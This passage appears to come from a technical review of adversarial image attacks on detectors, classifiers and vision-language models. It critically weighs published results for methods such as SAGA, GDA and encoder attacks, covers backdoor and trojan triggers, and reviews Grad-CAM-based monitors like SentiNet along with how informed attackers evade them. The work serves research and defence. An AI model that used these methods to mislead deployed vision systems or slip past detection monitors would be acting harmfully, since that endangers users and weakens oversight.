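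On some detectors, the choice of loss mattered much more than the map. AFOG-V, a variant that pushes the detector towards reporting nothing, reduced AlignDETR to 1.6, compared with 18.1 for the standard version. On DETA, the figures were 3.7 and 25.6. DETA is a transformer that brings back overlap pruning, so the standard attack may have suppressed the reported boxes, only for neighbouring boxes that would have been pruned to replace them.

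In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) dropped the pixel map and used PGD to disrupt the attention of tokens inside the detected boxes, for instance by pushing it towards an even spread over the whole image. With AFOG's budget and number of steps, this reduced DETR to 0.97, while random noise of the same size left it at 39.9. They call the result a new state of the art. It beat all eleven earlier attacks in their comparison, but that comparison included only the standard version of AFOG, not AFOG-V. On the six detectors that use DINO, a successor to DETR, AFOG-V's published scores are all lower than the even-spread attack's. On DINO with Swin-L, for example, AFOG-V reached 2.4 and the even spread 4.73, though a different target, which reverses the order of the attention weights, reached 1.44.

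### From convolutional detectors to transformers

An attacker without access to a transformer detector such as DETR might build the perturbation on a convolutional detector. This could fail because, as Jayasundara and colleagues explain, many attacks on convolutional detectors corrupt region proposals or objectness scores, and DETR has no corresponding component.

The published scores partly support this. Yahn and colleagues collected results for five attacks built on surrogate models, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice AFOG's. Four of them, including RAD and DAG, reduced DETR's mAP to between 24.7 and 28.6, and the fifth reduced it to 12.7. Swin's mAP stayed at 42.3 or higher under all five. These numbers come from another study, so the clean scores may differ from those in AFOG's tests. If DETR's clean mAP was 42.1, RAD reduced it by 35%, less than most of the convolutional detectors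 lost in RAD's own tests. But EfficientDet, which is convolutional, also lost 35%.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a more even comparison. They ran one attack, EBAD, on every pairing of seven detectors, with 500 COCO images, a limit of 10/255 and at most ten queries. The table gives the percentage of mAP that three of the targets lost:

| Surrogate | DETR | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 7.4% | 6.0% | 17.4% (itself) |
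| YOLOv3 | 8.0% | 22.8% (itself) | 10.2% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 3.8% | 14.0% |
| FCOS | 7.2% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| DETR | 8.0% (itself) | 4.9% | 9.0% |

Perturbations from the other convolutional detectors hurt DETR more than they hurt YOLOv3, even though YOLOv3 is also convolutional. DETR lost about the same share of its mAP whatever the surrogate, even when the surrogate was DETR itself. AFOG removed 90% of DETR's mAP, so EBAD is a weak attack on DETR, and a gap between architectures can't explain the low figures in the first column.

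In a further test on 26 detectors, Nguyen and colleagues found that transferred attacks generally did less damage to recent models, and suggested newer designs and larger training sets as reasons. RTMDet, a recent convolutional detector, lost less than 10%, as did two detectors trained on both images and text. Using four varied surrogates instead of two increased the damage to every unseen detector.

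Transfer between transformers is better evidence for a gap. At 8/255, perturbations that Jayasundara and colleagues built on DETR reduced a DINO detector's score from 49.2 to 12.19, and perturbations built on DINO reduced DETR's from 42.1 to 12.35. All five surrogate attacks in the AFOG comparison left DETR with a higher score, despite having twice the budget. This isn't a clean test, because the attacks differ as well as the surrogates. Transfer also seems weak in the opposite direction. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) found that perturbations built on DETR models worked on other DETR models but had limited effect on Faster R-CNN.

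## Vision-language models, which answer in text

An object detector still chooses from a fixed list of classes, even though it has no single class score. A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and replies in text. An attacker can perturb the image within the same budgets, but it's less clear which score a heatmap should explain, which region matters and what counts as a successful attack.

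### From image patches to words

These models usually have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. A projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the resulting image tokens together with the prompt and writes its reply one token at a time, where a text token is a word or part of a word. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the whole chain as

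$$\text{reply}=L\big(M(f(x)),\,T\big),$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $M$ the projector, $L$ the language model, $x$ the image and $T$ the prompt.

When a vision-language model replies with one word, it still resembles a classifier. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes a white-box PGD attack on PaliGemma 2, a small open model, using a photograph of a red traffic light and a fixed question about whether to stop or go. After four steps, "stop" had a logit of 13.1 and "go" had 11.8. After 20 steps, the logits were 5.6 and 13.7, so the answer had changed to "go". The post treats the model as a classifier with one class for each token. The same procedure could therefore also make the model answer "eject", which a traffic-light classifier would not include as a class.

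For a one-word answer, one could compute a heatmap for the logit of "stop", or for the difference between the logits of "stop" and "go". A longer description involves dozens of word choices, each of which depends on the words before it, and a heatmap for "dog" explains only one of them. An attack that only changes "dog" to "puppy" fails, because the description still means much the same thing. The prompt also affects which part of the image matters, since the answer depends on the traffic light if the question is about the light's colour and on the sky if it is about the weather. A single heatmap of the image therefore can't suit both questions.

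### Cross-modal attention

Attention is the calculation that moves information between a transformer's tokens. When the language model is about to produce a word, it gives each image token $i$ a score $z_i$. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Cross-modal attention weights determine how much each image token contributes at a given step. Researchers call them cross-modal because they connect words to parts of a picture.

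In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) turn these weights into a map. They prompt an open model to describe the image and take the weights from one of its layers. They rescale the weights to sum to 1 over the image, then average them over all the words in the reply. For their preferred model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the map has 24 × 24 cells.

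Grad-CAM uses gradients to find the activations that support a chosen output. An attention map, which needs no gradient or chosen output, shows where the model drew information from, but not whether that information favoured one word over another. A patch can receive a lot of attention and support two rival words equally, like the fur in the dog-or-wolf example.

Attention weights also add up to 1, so a patch can lose attention just because another patch's score rose. Grad-CAM values have no fixed total, so suppressing one hot region doesn't necessarily make another hotter.

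### Where the attention goes

Kwak and colleagues first tested whether regions with more attention are more sensitive to attack. They paired ten images with five target texts and chose 20 random regions for each pair. In each region, they took one gradient step and recorded the change in the attack's loss. Attention correlated positively with the change in loss in most layers of the three open models. They then used the layer with the highest correlation in each model. Picking the best of many layers makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is, and ten images is a small sample.

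They next asked what happens to the rest of the map when an attack suppresses its hottest region. Suppose four patches have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attack lowers the first weight to 0.1. If the scores of the other patches stay the same, softmax multiplies their weights by the same factor, here 1.5, giving 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15. In general, if a hotspot with a total weight of $m$ loses an amount $\Delta$, the average attention $\bar a_R$ of any other region $R$ should rise by

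$$\bar a_R\,\frac{\Delta}{1-m}.$$

The second-hottest region therefore gains the most per patch and is the natural place to attack next. The ranking outside the hotspot stays the same, so the attacker can work out the whole order from the original map.

In tests on 1,000 image–text pairs, attention shifted in the predicted direction. The hottest 10% of patches lost about half of their attention. The next 10% gained 43% and the remaining 80% gained 27%, whereas the averages in the study imply a gain of about 32% everywhere outside the hotspot. The coldest 80% still received most of the displaced attention, because it has eight times as many patches as the next-hottest 10%.

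Kwak and colleagues report a correlation of $r=0.409$ between the predicted and actual change, averaged over everything outside the hotspot. With weights that add up to 1, however, the rest of the image gains exactly what the hotspot loses, so the two averages should be identical and the correlation should be 1. The published figure must come from a different calculation than the one they describe. The correlation for the second-hottest region alone, 0.363, is a better test, but it supports the formula only modestly, because a larger loss from the hotspot leaves more attention for every other region, however the regions share it.

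### Visiting regions in order

SAGA (Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack) builds on this idea. It computes the attention map once, from the clean image, and changes small regions in descending order of attention. The area from which it chooses regions grows in ten stages, from the tenth of the patches with the highest attention to the whole image. Unlike an attack with a fixed hard mask, SAGA can therefore eventually make changes almost anywhere.

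The attack is targeted, meaning that it tries to make the model give a chosen false description of the image, such as two giraffes in a zoo. The gradients come from three versions of CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The attack perturbs the image to move its vector towards that of the chosen text, and relies on the perturbation transferring to the model under attack.

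Kwak and colleagues compared SAGA with M-Attack, which works on randomly chosen crops of the image, and FOA-Attack, which also matches the features of local patches. They used 1,000 images, an L∞ limit of 16/255 and 300 steps, and all three attacks used the same CLIP encoders. A separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, scored the similarity between each reply and the target text from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.5.

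| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
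| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

SAGA had the highest success rate on every model, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Its changes to the images were also smaller, with an L2 size 11% below M-Attack's. The other attacks could have made the same changes under the same L∞ limit, so SAGA's advantage must come from a better search or better transfer.

### How much the map contributes

Kwak and colleagues also ran SAGA's schedule with random regions and with the coldest regions. This is similar to the shuffled and inverted maps in the equal-budget test on classifiers. M-Attack is included here for comparison:

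| Regions changed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, no schedule | 36% | 57% |
| Schedule, coldest regions | 46.2% | 60.5% |
| Schedule, random regions | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Schedule, hottest regions | 51.8% | 64.8% |

On Gemini, the schedule with random regions accounts for about 11 of the 16 points by which SAGA beat M-Attack. The attention map adds fewer than 5 points on Gemini and about 2 on Qwen, where the gain could be chance, since each rate has a sampling error of about 3 points either way. Even starting with the coldest regions beat M-Attack on both models. The order of the changes therefore matters less than Kwak and colleagues' explanation suggests, and something else about the schedule must help. Working on one region for several consecutive steps may give a more coherent change than moving to a new random crop at every step.

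A version that used the same attention map but kept to a single hotspot had an average success rate of 0.35 on four models, compared with 0.49 for the full schedule. It also did worse on all four than M-Attack, which uses no map. This is expected under an L∞ limit, which lets an attack change every pixel by up to the same amount, because keeping to one region leaves the changes allowed elsewhere unused.

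With five stages instead of ten, SAGA's average on the same four models fell to 0.43, only about 3 points above FOA-Attack. SAGA uses ten stages because they worked best on these models, which were also targets in the main test, so its lead there may be slightly too large. The lead also shrank to about 2 points when the models used DPS, a defence designed for vision-language models.

### Judging success from text

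It is easy to check whether a classifier's label has changed, but with free text someone has to decide whether descriptions such as "a dog on a beach" and "a puppy near the sea" mean the same thing. Kwak and colleagues told their judge to give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. A reply that mentions giraffes but not the building, rocks or trees in the target text could therefore count as a success.

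They repeated the comparison with other thresholds on four models. These are the averages for three of them, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Similarity must exceed | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

SAGA stays ahead at every threshold, but its success rate for the same replies ranges from 70% to 21% depending on the threshold used. Saying that it fools a model on half of the images therefore means little without stating the threshold.

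The fourth model, GPT-5 mini, is left out because its reported success rates are inconsistent. M-Attack's success rate against it is 0.24 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.35 at a threshold of 0.5, and FOA-Attack's rises from 0.34 to 0.36. Raising the threshold can't produce more successes from the same scores. The increase from 0.36 to 0.42 that Kwak and colleagues report for GPT-5 mini is therefore less reliable than the increase from 0.25 to 0.35 for Gemini 3 Pro.

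The ranking can also depend on the measure. In a second test, Kwak and colleagues counted how many keywords from the target text appeared in the reply. SAGA did best on three models, but FOA-Attack was slightly ahead on Llama 4 Maverick.

Zhang and colleagues used a different kind of judge, a vision-language model that is given the clean image and checks whether the reply could reasonably describe it. This suits an untargeted attack, where any wrong description counts as a success. They compared four judges on 100 examples. Pairs of judges agreed 84% to 98% of the time, and all four agreed on 82 examples. The judges were fairly consistent, but all four were GPT or Gemini models and could share the same mistakes, and the test didn't include human judges.

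Other differences between studies can matter even more. M-Attack had a success rate of 62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B in SAGA's tests but only 25.66% on the same model in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026). *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) defines success differently again, by the target model's answer when asked whether the altered image and text match. It found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. This comparison is more informative than one between rates from different studies because both groups of models were given the same test.

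Models newer than SAGA's targets remain vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) extend FOA-Attack and report that their version outperforms earlier transfer attacks. It matches features of the altered image to those of a target image and doesn't use an attention map to choose regions.

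### Attacking the image encoder alone

An attacker can also target the image encoder alone. All the visual information in the reply passes through the encoder, so a perturbation that badly distorts the encoder's output will probably make the description inaccurate, whichever image regions the language model relies on.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) tested this on four open models, with full access to each encoder. They used two attacks, neither of which uses a heatmap. The untargeted attack pushes the encoder's output for the altered image away from its output for the original, while the targeted attack pulls it towards the output for another, randomly chosen image.

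With an L∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13/255, the untargeted attack, which aims only to ruin the model's description, succeeded on 93% to 99.8% of images. The targeted attack, which aims to replace the description with a chosen one, was much less reliable. It succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Raising the limit to 0.2 made no difference on Phi.

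A small language model judged whether two descriptions had different main ideas. Zini and colleagues don't report how often the model found a difference between two descriptions of the same unaltered image, so the untargeted rates may be somewhat too high.

The encoder contains only 1.6% to 18% of each model's parameters, so the attack takes little computation. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack made an adversarial image in about 100 seconds, whereas an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes. But Zini and colleagues attacked each model through its own encoder and left transfer between models to future research.

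Zhang and colleagues divide that transfer into two steps. The perturbation must first disturb the target's encoder, which may differ from the surrogate's. The disturbance must then pass through the projector and language model and change the reply. Their tests show how much the first step matters. Against LLaVA, which uses the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14, their attack succeeded on 55.4% of images when they built it on that encoder, 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text.

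### Different models, different regions

Heatmaps transfer even less reliably than perturbations. Zhang and colleagues took the 20% of patches that each model ranked most important and measured the overlap between models by IoU. Two random selections of 20% would have an IoU of about 0.11.

| Maps compared | IoU | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and large CLIP encoder | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and small CLIP encoder | 0.095 | −0.067 |
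| SigLIP and caption-based map | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| LLaVA and large CLIP encoder | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and small CLIP encoder | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and caption-based map | 0.223 | 0.325 |

LLaVA's map overlaps with the map from the large CLIP encoder no more than expected by chance, even though LLaVA uses that encoder. The patches that matter most within the encoder are therefore not the ones the language model relies on to write its reply. Zhang and colleagues show an example in which one encoder relies on a few patches while another draws on several regions of the same picture.

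The caption-based map comes from Grad-ECLIP, which is closer to Grad-CAM than plain attention is. It starts from a caption of the image and uses the similarity $S$ between CLIP's outputs for the image and the caption in place of a class logit. The score of patch $i$ is

$$s_i=\alpha_i\,\big(v_i\cdot\nabla S\big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the patch's attention weight, $v_i$ is the information it contributes, and $\nabla S$ is the gradient of the similarity. A patch scores highly if it receives attention and also makes the image match the caption. The caption takes the place of the missing class, so a different caption would give a different map.

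This map agrees with LLaVA better than the others do, but with an IoU of 0.223, the two share only about 36% of their most important patches, compared with 20% by chance. Covering the patches the map selected removed more of the original keywords from the model's descriptions than covering random patches did. The map therefore identifies evidence that matters, but it misses much of what a particular model uses.

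Zhang and colleagues used the map in an untargeted attack, the Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA). The attack allows every pixel a small change and divides the rest of the allowance according to the map. If the average allowance is 8/255 and 20% of it is spread evenly, a pixel with three times the average heat may change by about 21/255. The attack also uses new loss terms that separate the image from its caption, both as a whole and phrase by phrase.

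GDA succeeded on 55.4% of images against LLaVA, 39.0% against Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% against InternVL3. The best earlier attack reached 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%. Replacing the map with a uniform limit of 8/255 per pixel lowered GDA's success by about 6 to 8 points, so most of its advantage over earlier attacks seems to depend on the map. But the guided version could exceed 8/255 in hot areas. Without a test using a shuffled map, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the location of those areas and how much from allowing some pixels to change more.

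More varied surrogates made a much larger difference. With a single CLIP encoder, GDA succeeded on 16.6% of images against GPT-4o and 12.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Using three CLIP encoders and randomly varied inputs raised these rates to 80.0% and 66.8%.

### Using one model's map against another

SAGA's map from Qwen3-VL-8B helped against ten models, even though maps from different models overlap so little. Most of the improvement on Gemini remained when random regions replaced the map, so the map contributes little and a poor one can't do much harm.

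Kwak and colleagues also tested maps from different models. Against LLaVA-1.5-7B, SAGA succeeded 69% and 71% of the time with maps from two LLaVA models and 67% with the map from Qwen3-VL-8B. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, it succeeded 65% of the time with the Qwen map and 61% and 63% with the LLaVA maps. The success rate with random regions had been 62.9% against the same model, so the LLaVA maps gave no apparent benefit. Maps from the target's own family worked slightly better, but the differences are again close to the sampling error.

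SAGA did no better with the average of three models' maps than with the best single map. Combining heatmaps had helped Xia and colleagues' attack on classifiers, but they used the highest value at each pixel. An average weakens any region that only one model's map highlights.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, present VISTA, which uses a model's replies rather than attention maps to choose which regions to attack. It covers parts of the image and scores each part by how much the reply changes. This requires no access to the model's internals, and it measures an effect on the text rather than the flow of information inside the model. Against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they report success rates of up to 97% when the replies came from the target itself and up to 93% when they came from an open model. These are the best results in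 each setting, so the 4-point gap is only a rough guide to how much the success rate falls when an attacker uses another model's replies.

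## Classifiers monitored through their own heatmaps

The attacks described so far only had to change a classifier's answer. Some systems also run a monitor that rejects suspicious images, so an attack must get past the monitor too. Several monitors use Grad-CAM heatmaps, as some attacks do. The attacker usually computes the heatmap for the true class on the clean image, whereas the monitor receives only the altered image and computes the heatmap for whichever class the network now predicts.

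### Why a concentrated change leaves a trace

In a CAM network, a class's logit is the average of the contributions of all the cells in the last grid. Suppose the grid has 7 × 7 cells and the attacker needs to raise the target's logit by 10. An attack on the whole image can do this by raising every cell's contribution by 10, but a patch that affects only one cell has to raise that cell's contribution by 490, which produces an obvious peak in the target's heatmap. Real patches affect several cells, and in other networks Grad-CAM only approximates these contributions, but concentrating an attack in a smaller area still generally makes that area hotter in the heatmap.

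An attack that lowers the true class's score may leave no peak in the monitor's heatmap. In the dog-or-wolf example, the attacker can flip the label to "wolf" by weakening the muzzle features, which contribute nothing to the wolf logit. The heatmap for "wolf" is then blank where the attacker changed the image.

### Pasting the suspicious region onto other images

A peak isn't proof of an attack, because clean photographs produce peaks too. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, therefore added a second test. Their monitor, SentiNet, targets changes that occupy a connected part of the image and work on many different images, such as a printed sticker. In one of their experiments, a patch next to a banana made VGG-16 output "toaster". SentiNet checks such an image in four steps:

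1. It computes the Grad-CAM map for "toaster" and keeps everything above 15% of the peak.
2. This region may include part of the banana. SentiNet runs the classifier on separate segments of the picture, takes the two most confident classes other than "toaster", and subtracts their heatmaps' regions from the first one. It tests both the original region and the trimmed versions.
3. It pastes the contents of each region onto 100 clean images and counts how many become "toaster".
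4. It fills the same region with noise, pastes that onto the clean images, and records the classifier's average confidence.

The fourth step is a control for size. A large, harmless object can change the label simply by covering what was underneath, but noise of the same size would then disrupt the classifier too. The expected results are:

| Region | Images that take the pasted label | Confidence with noise instead |
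|---|---|---|
| Small harmless object | Few | High |
| Large harmless object | Many | Low |
| Adversarial patch | Many | High |

SentiNet flags an image when the two numbers together are unusually high. Chou and colleagues set the boundary using only clean images, so the monitor needs no examples of attacks.

They tested it on three kinds of attack. For a trojan trigger, the attacker edits a finished network's weights so that it responds to a chosen pattern. For a backdoor, the attacker adds marked images to the training data. An adversarial patch works on a network that nobody has tampered with. The detection rates below count only attacks that fooled the network:

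| Target and attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Face classifier, trojan trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road-sign detector, backdoor | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet classifier, one patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet classifier, two patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet classifier, printed patch on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

In the single-patch test, 338 of 400 patched images fooled the classifier and SentiNet caught 333 of those, so five of the 400 attacks got past both. The road-sign detector did worst, which Chou and colleagues attribute to its coarser heatmaps, whose cells add unrelated parts of the sign to the suspicious region.

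The published average detection rate, 96.22%, includes the face test twice, once for each of two noise patterns, and leaves out the printed patch. Averaging the five rows above gives 95.1%, with false alarms on 6.6% of clean images. Because most images are clean, false alarms can far outnumber attacks. If one image in a thousand carried a patch, a 4.8% false-alarm rate would produce about 48 false alarms for every real attack. The check took about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly to find the segments. Chou and colleagues consider this speed acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for driving.

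### Why faint perturbations may pass

SentiNet's paste test works only if the patch keeps its effect when pasted onto another image. A PGD perturbation may have no effect on another image because the attacker computes it for a specific one. It also has no clear outline. In Qian and colleagues' soft-mask attack, the altered region covered about three quarters of a CIFAR-10 image. Pasting a region that size would cover most of the other image, as would the noise used as a control, so the test result would resemble that of a large harmless object.

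Chou and colleagues didn't test SentiNet on faint perturbations, so its detection rates don't apply to most of the heatmap-guided attacks described earlier. They also list patches made for a single image, disjoint patches and very large objects as possible problems. In the two-patch test, SentiNet found both patches 97.4% of the time, but large, partly transparent objects could escape detection and still fool the classifier 90% of the time.

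More recent backdoors exploit the same assumption. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many classical defences work against reusable patches but work less well when the trigger changes with the image.

Other patch detectors avoid choosing one hot region. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchGuard++ covers every possible region of the network's feature map in turn and checks the predictions for a telltale pattern. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) applies 20 thresholds to the activations of the network's first layer, and a small second network examines how the clusters of active cells change from one threshold to the next. On ImageNet, SpaNN correctly classified 96.7% of images as clean or attacked when the attacks used one patch, slightly below the 97.7% of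 an older detector, Themis. With four patches, SpaNN reached 97.3% and Themis 57.8%. But SpaNN has to be trained on examples of patch attacks, and it was tested only on patches.

### Adding the heatmap to the image

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, aimed to detect faint perturbations. They observed that an attacked image and its clean original have different Grad-CAM maps. A monitor has no clean original to compare against, so they overlaid the heatmap on the incoming image, ran the classifier again, and flagged the image if the label changed. They reasoned that emphasising the evidence for a correct label should not change that label.

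The heatmap alone detected attacks poorly. At the strongest setting on ResNet-50, it flagged 83.3% of FGSM images and 77.2% of C&W images, but also 76.3% of clean images, so it barely distinguished C&W images from clean ones.

Ye and colleagues improved the results by adding one of two simple changes, swapping the red and blue channels or subtracting the average brightness. They also tested these changes without the heatmap, which makes it possible to see what the map contributes. These are the results on VGG-16, with the heatmap at 10% strength:

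| Check | Clean flagged | FGSM detected | C&W detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 5.2% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| Colour swap | 5.2% | 70.7% | 53.6% |
| Colour swap and heatmap | 5.7% | 69.5% | 47.8% |
| Brightness shift | 6.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| Brightness shift and heatmap | 6.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |

At the same false-alarm rate, swapping two colour channels detected almost four times as many FGSM images as the heatmap did. Adding the heatmap to the colour swap made detection slightly worse. Adding it to the brightness shift made no difference for FGSM and improved detection by 5.8 points for C&W. The combined method's success therefore comes mainly from disturbing the perturbation, which doesn't require a heatmap.

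Feature squeezing detected 91.5% of the C&W images but also flagged 21.4% of clean ones. Ye and colleagues nonetheless call their own approach more general. They left out their CIFAR-10 results, partly because heatmaps of such small images are poor. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the colour swap could evade it, and they expect the heatmap to prevent this but don't test it.

### Correcting the highlighted region

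Kao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, tried to restore the right label to attacked images, because a driving system can't reject an image and wait for another. They assume that a reliable detector has already identified the attacked images, which leaves out a large part of the problem. Their method uses Integrated Grad-CAM, a combination of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, to find the region that supports the wrong label. It then blurs or deletes randomly chosen pixels there, repeats this several times and chooses a label based on the results.

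They compared this with blurring the whole image and with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs images. They also tried iGOS, which searches directly for the pixels whose removal most reduces a class's score. The table gives the share of attacked images that regained the right label, for a ResNet and 15 ImageNet classes:

| Correction | FGSM, L∞ | PGD, L∞ | C&W, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur whole image | 15.4% | 28.6% | 17.4% |
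| Blur Grad-CAM region | 42.3% | 42.9% | 60.9% |
| Blur Integrated Grad-CAM region | 53.8% | 53.6% | 69.6% |
| Autoencoder | 64.4% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| iGOS with JPEG compression | 73.1% | 92.9% | 95.0% |

Blurring only the highlighted region worked much better than blurring the whole image, probably because it preserved more of the original object. On MNIST, however, blurring the whole image did better against all seven attacks. Kao and colleagues concede that their CAM-based methods don't beat the baselines overall.

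The deletion tests suggest that the region matters less than one might expect. On ImageNet, deleting pixels in the Integrated Grad-CAM region restored 17.9% to 45.8% of labels, depending on the attack. For six of the seven attacks, this was within the range for random deletion over the whole image. The success of iGOS fits the earlier evidence that a map of what changes the output is more useful than a map of what supports it.

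Correction makes more sense for a visible patch than for a faint perturbation, which leaves no distinct object to remove. Februus, a backdoor defence described in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), uses Grad-CAM to find a suspected trigger, removes that region and fills it in with a generative network. It can handle triggers that cover up to a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image.

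### Masking features before training

Another approach changes what the network learns. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, used Grad-CAM to mask the training images and retrained a small CNN on them. One version of the mask deleted areas with low heatmap values, and another blurred them. A third removed areas that the small CNN's heatmap highlighted but a ResNet-50's didn't, on the assumption that these features were unreliable.

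The third version raised accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 from 28.26% to 30.37% at $\epsilon=0.01$, and from 9.56% to 10.66% at $\epsilon=0.1$. The blurred version seemed to help more against PGD. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the original network got every image wrong, while the retrained one reached 9.89% accuracy.

However, CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that always gave the same answer would score 10%. The retrained network scored between 9.31% and 10.46% at every $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.1. On CIFAR-100, where always giving the same answer would score 1%, it scored about 1%. These results are no better than guessing, so they don't show a useful defence even against ordinary PGD.

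Later research gives Grad-CAM masks a smaller role. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses them in adversarial training and tests the network with AutoAttack, a demanding standard set of attacks. Accuracy under attack was 54.56% with Grad-CAM masks, 55.08% with Integrated Gradients and 56.10% with SAM, a general-purpose model that outlines objects. Grad-CAM scored lowest of the five mask generators tested, but only 1.5 points below the best. SAM's masks don't depend on the classifier, so an accurate outline of the object seems more useful here than a heatmap of the classifier's evidence. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) replaces Grad-CAM with LIME, another explanation method, and reports substantial gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

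### Attackers who know about the monitor

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that heatmaps from several gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, can be manipulated while the prediction stays nearly the same. Attacks designed only to fool the classifier may therefore not be the worst the monitor will face. A detector that looks reliable against such attacks often fails once the attacker takes the detector into account, according to *GraphRectify* (2026).

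SentiNet is the only Grad-CAM defence with results detailed above that was tested against an attacker who knew how it worked. Chou and colleagues found that hiding a patch from the heatmap made the patch less effective against the classifier. At the best trade-off between these two goals, about 10% of attempts both fooled the classifier and kept the patch largely out of the heatmap's region.

That figure is an average over 40 patches, and a real attacker would use the best one. However, a patch counted as hidden if less than half of it overlapped the region, and SentiNet's paste test might still have caught the part inside. Chou and colleagues tested attacks on the monitor's parts separately and dismissed some attacks by argument alone, so the success rate against the complete system is uncertain. The result also depends on the attacker controlling only part of the image, but a faint perturbation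 can cover all of it.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues found a similar conflict between stealth and effect when they designed patches to evade SpaNN while attacking an object detector. As they prioritised evasion more, the patches lost their effect on the object detector faster than SpaNN's detection rate fell. The same patches also evaded Themis and Jedi, another patch detector, although they were not designed to. They did so far more often than the informed attacks in the original Themis and Jedi papers. The adaptive test in a defence's original paper can therefore be too weak, and other researchers need to repeat it with different attacks.

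In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), attacks designed with knowledge of the defence substantially weakened many defences. They easily bypassed SAC, but PAD, which uses the segmentation model SAM to outline suspicious regions, held up well. The study attributes PAD's resistance partly to the difficulty of optimising an attack through such a complex model, so a better optimiser might still succeed. The defence in *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), built for vision-language models, uses gradients to find and mask the most influential image tokens. It kept some of its protection against three attacks designed with full knowledge of how it selects and masks tokens.
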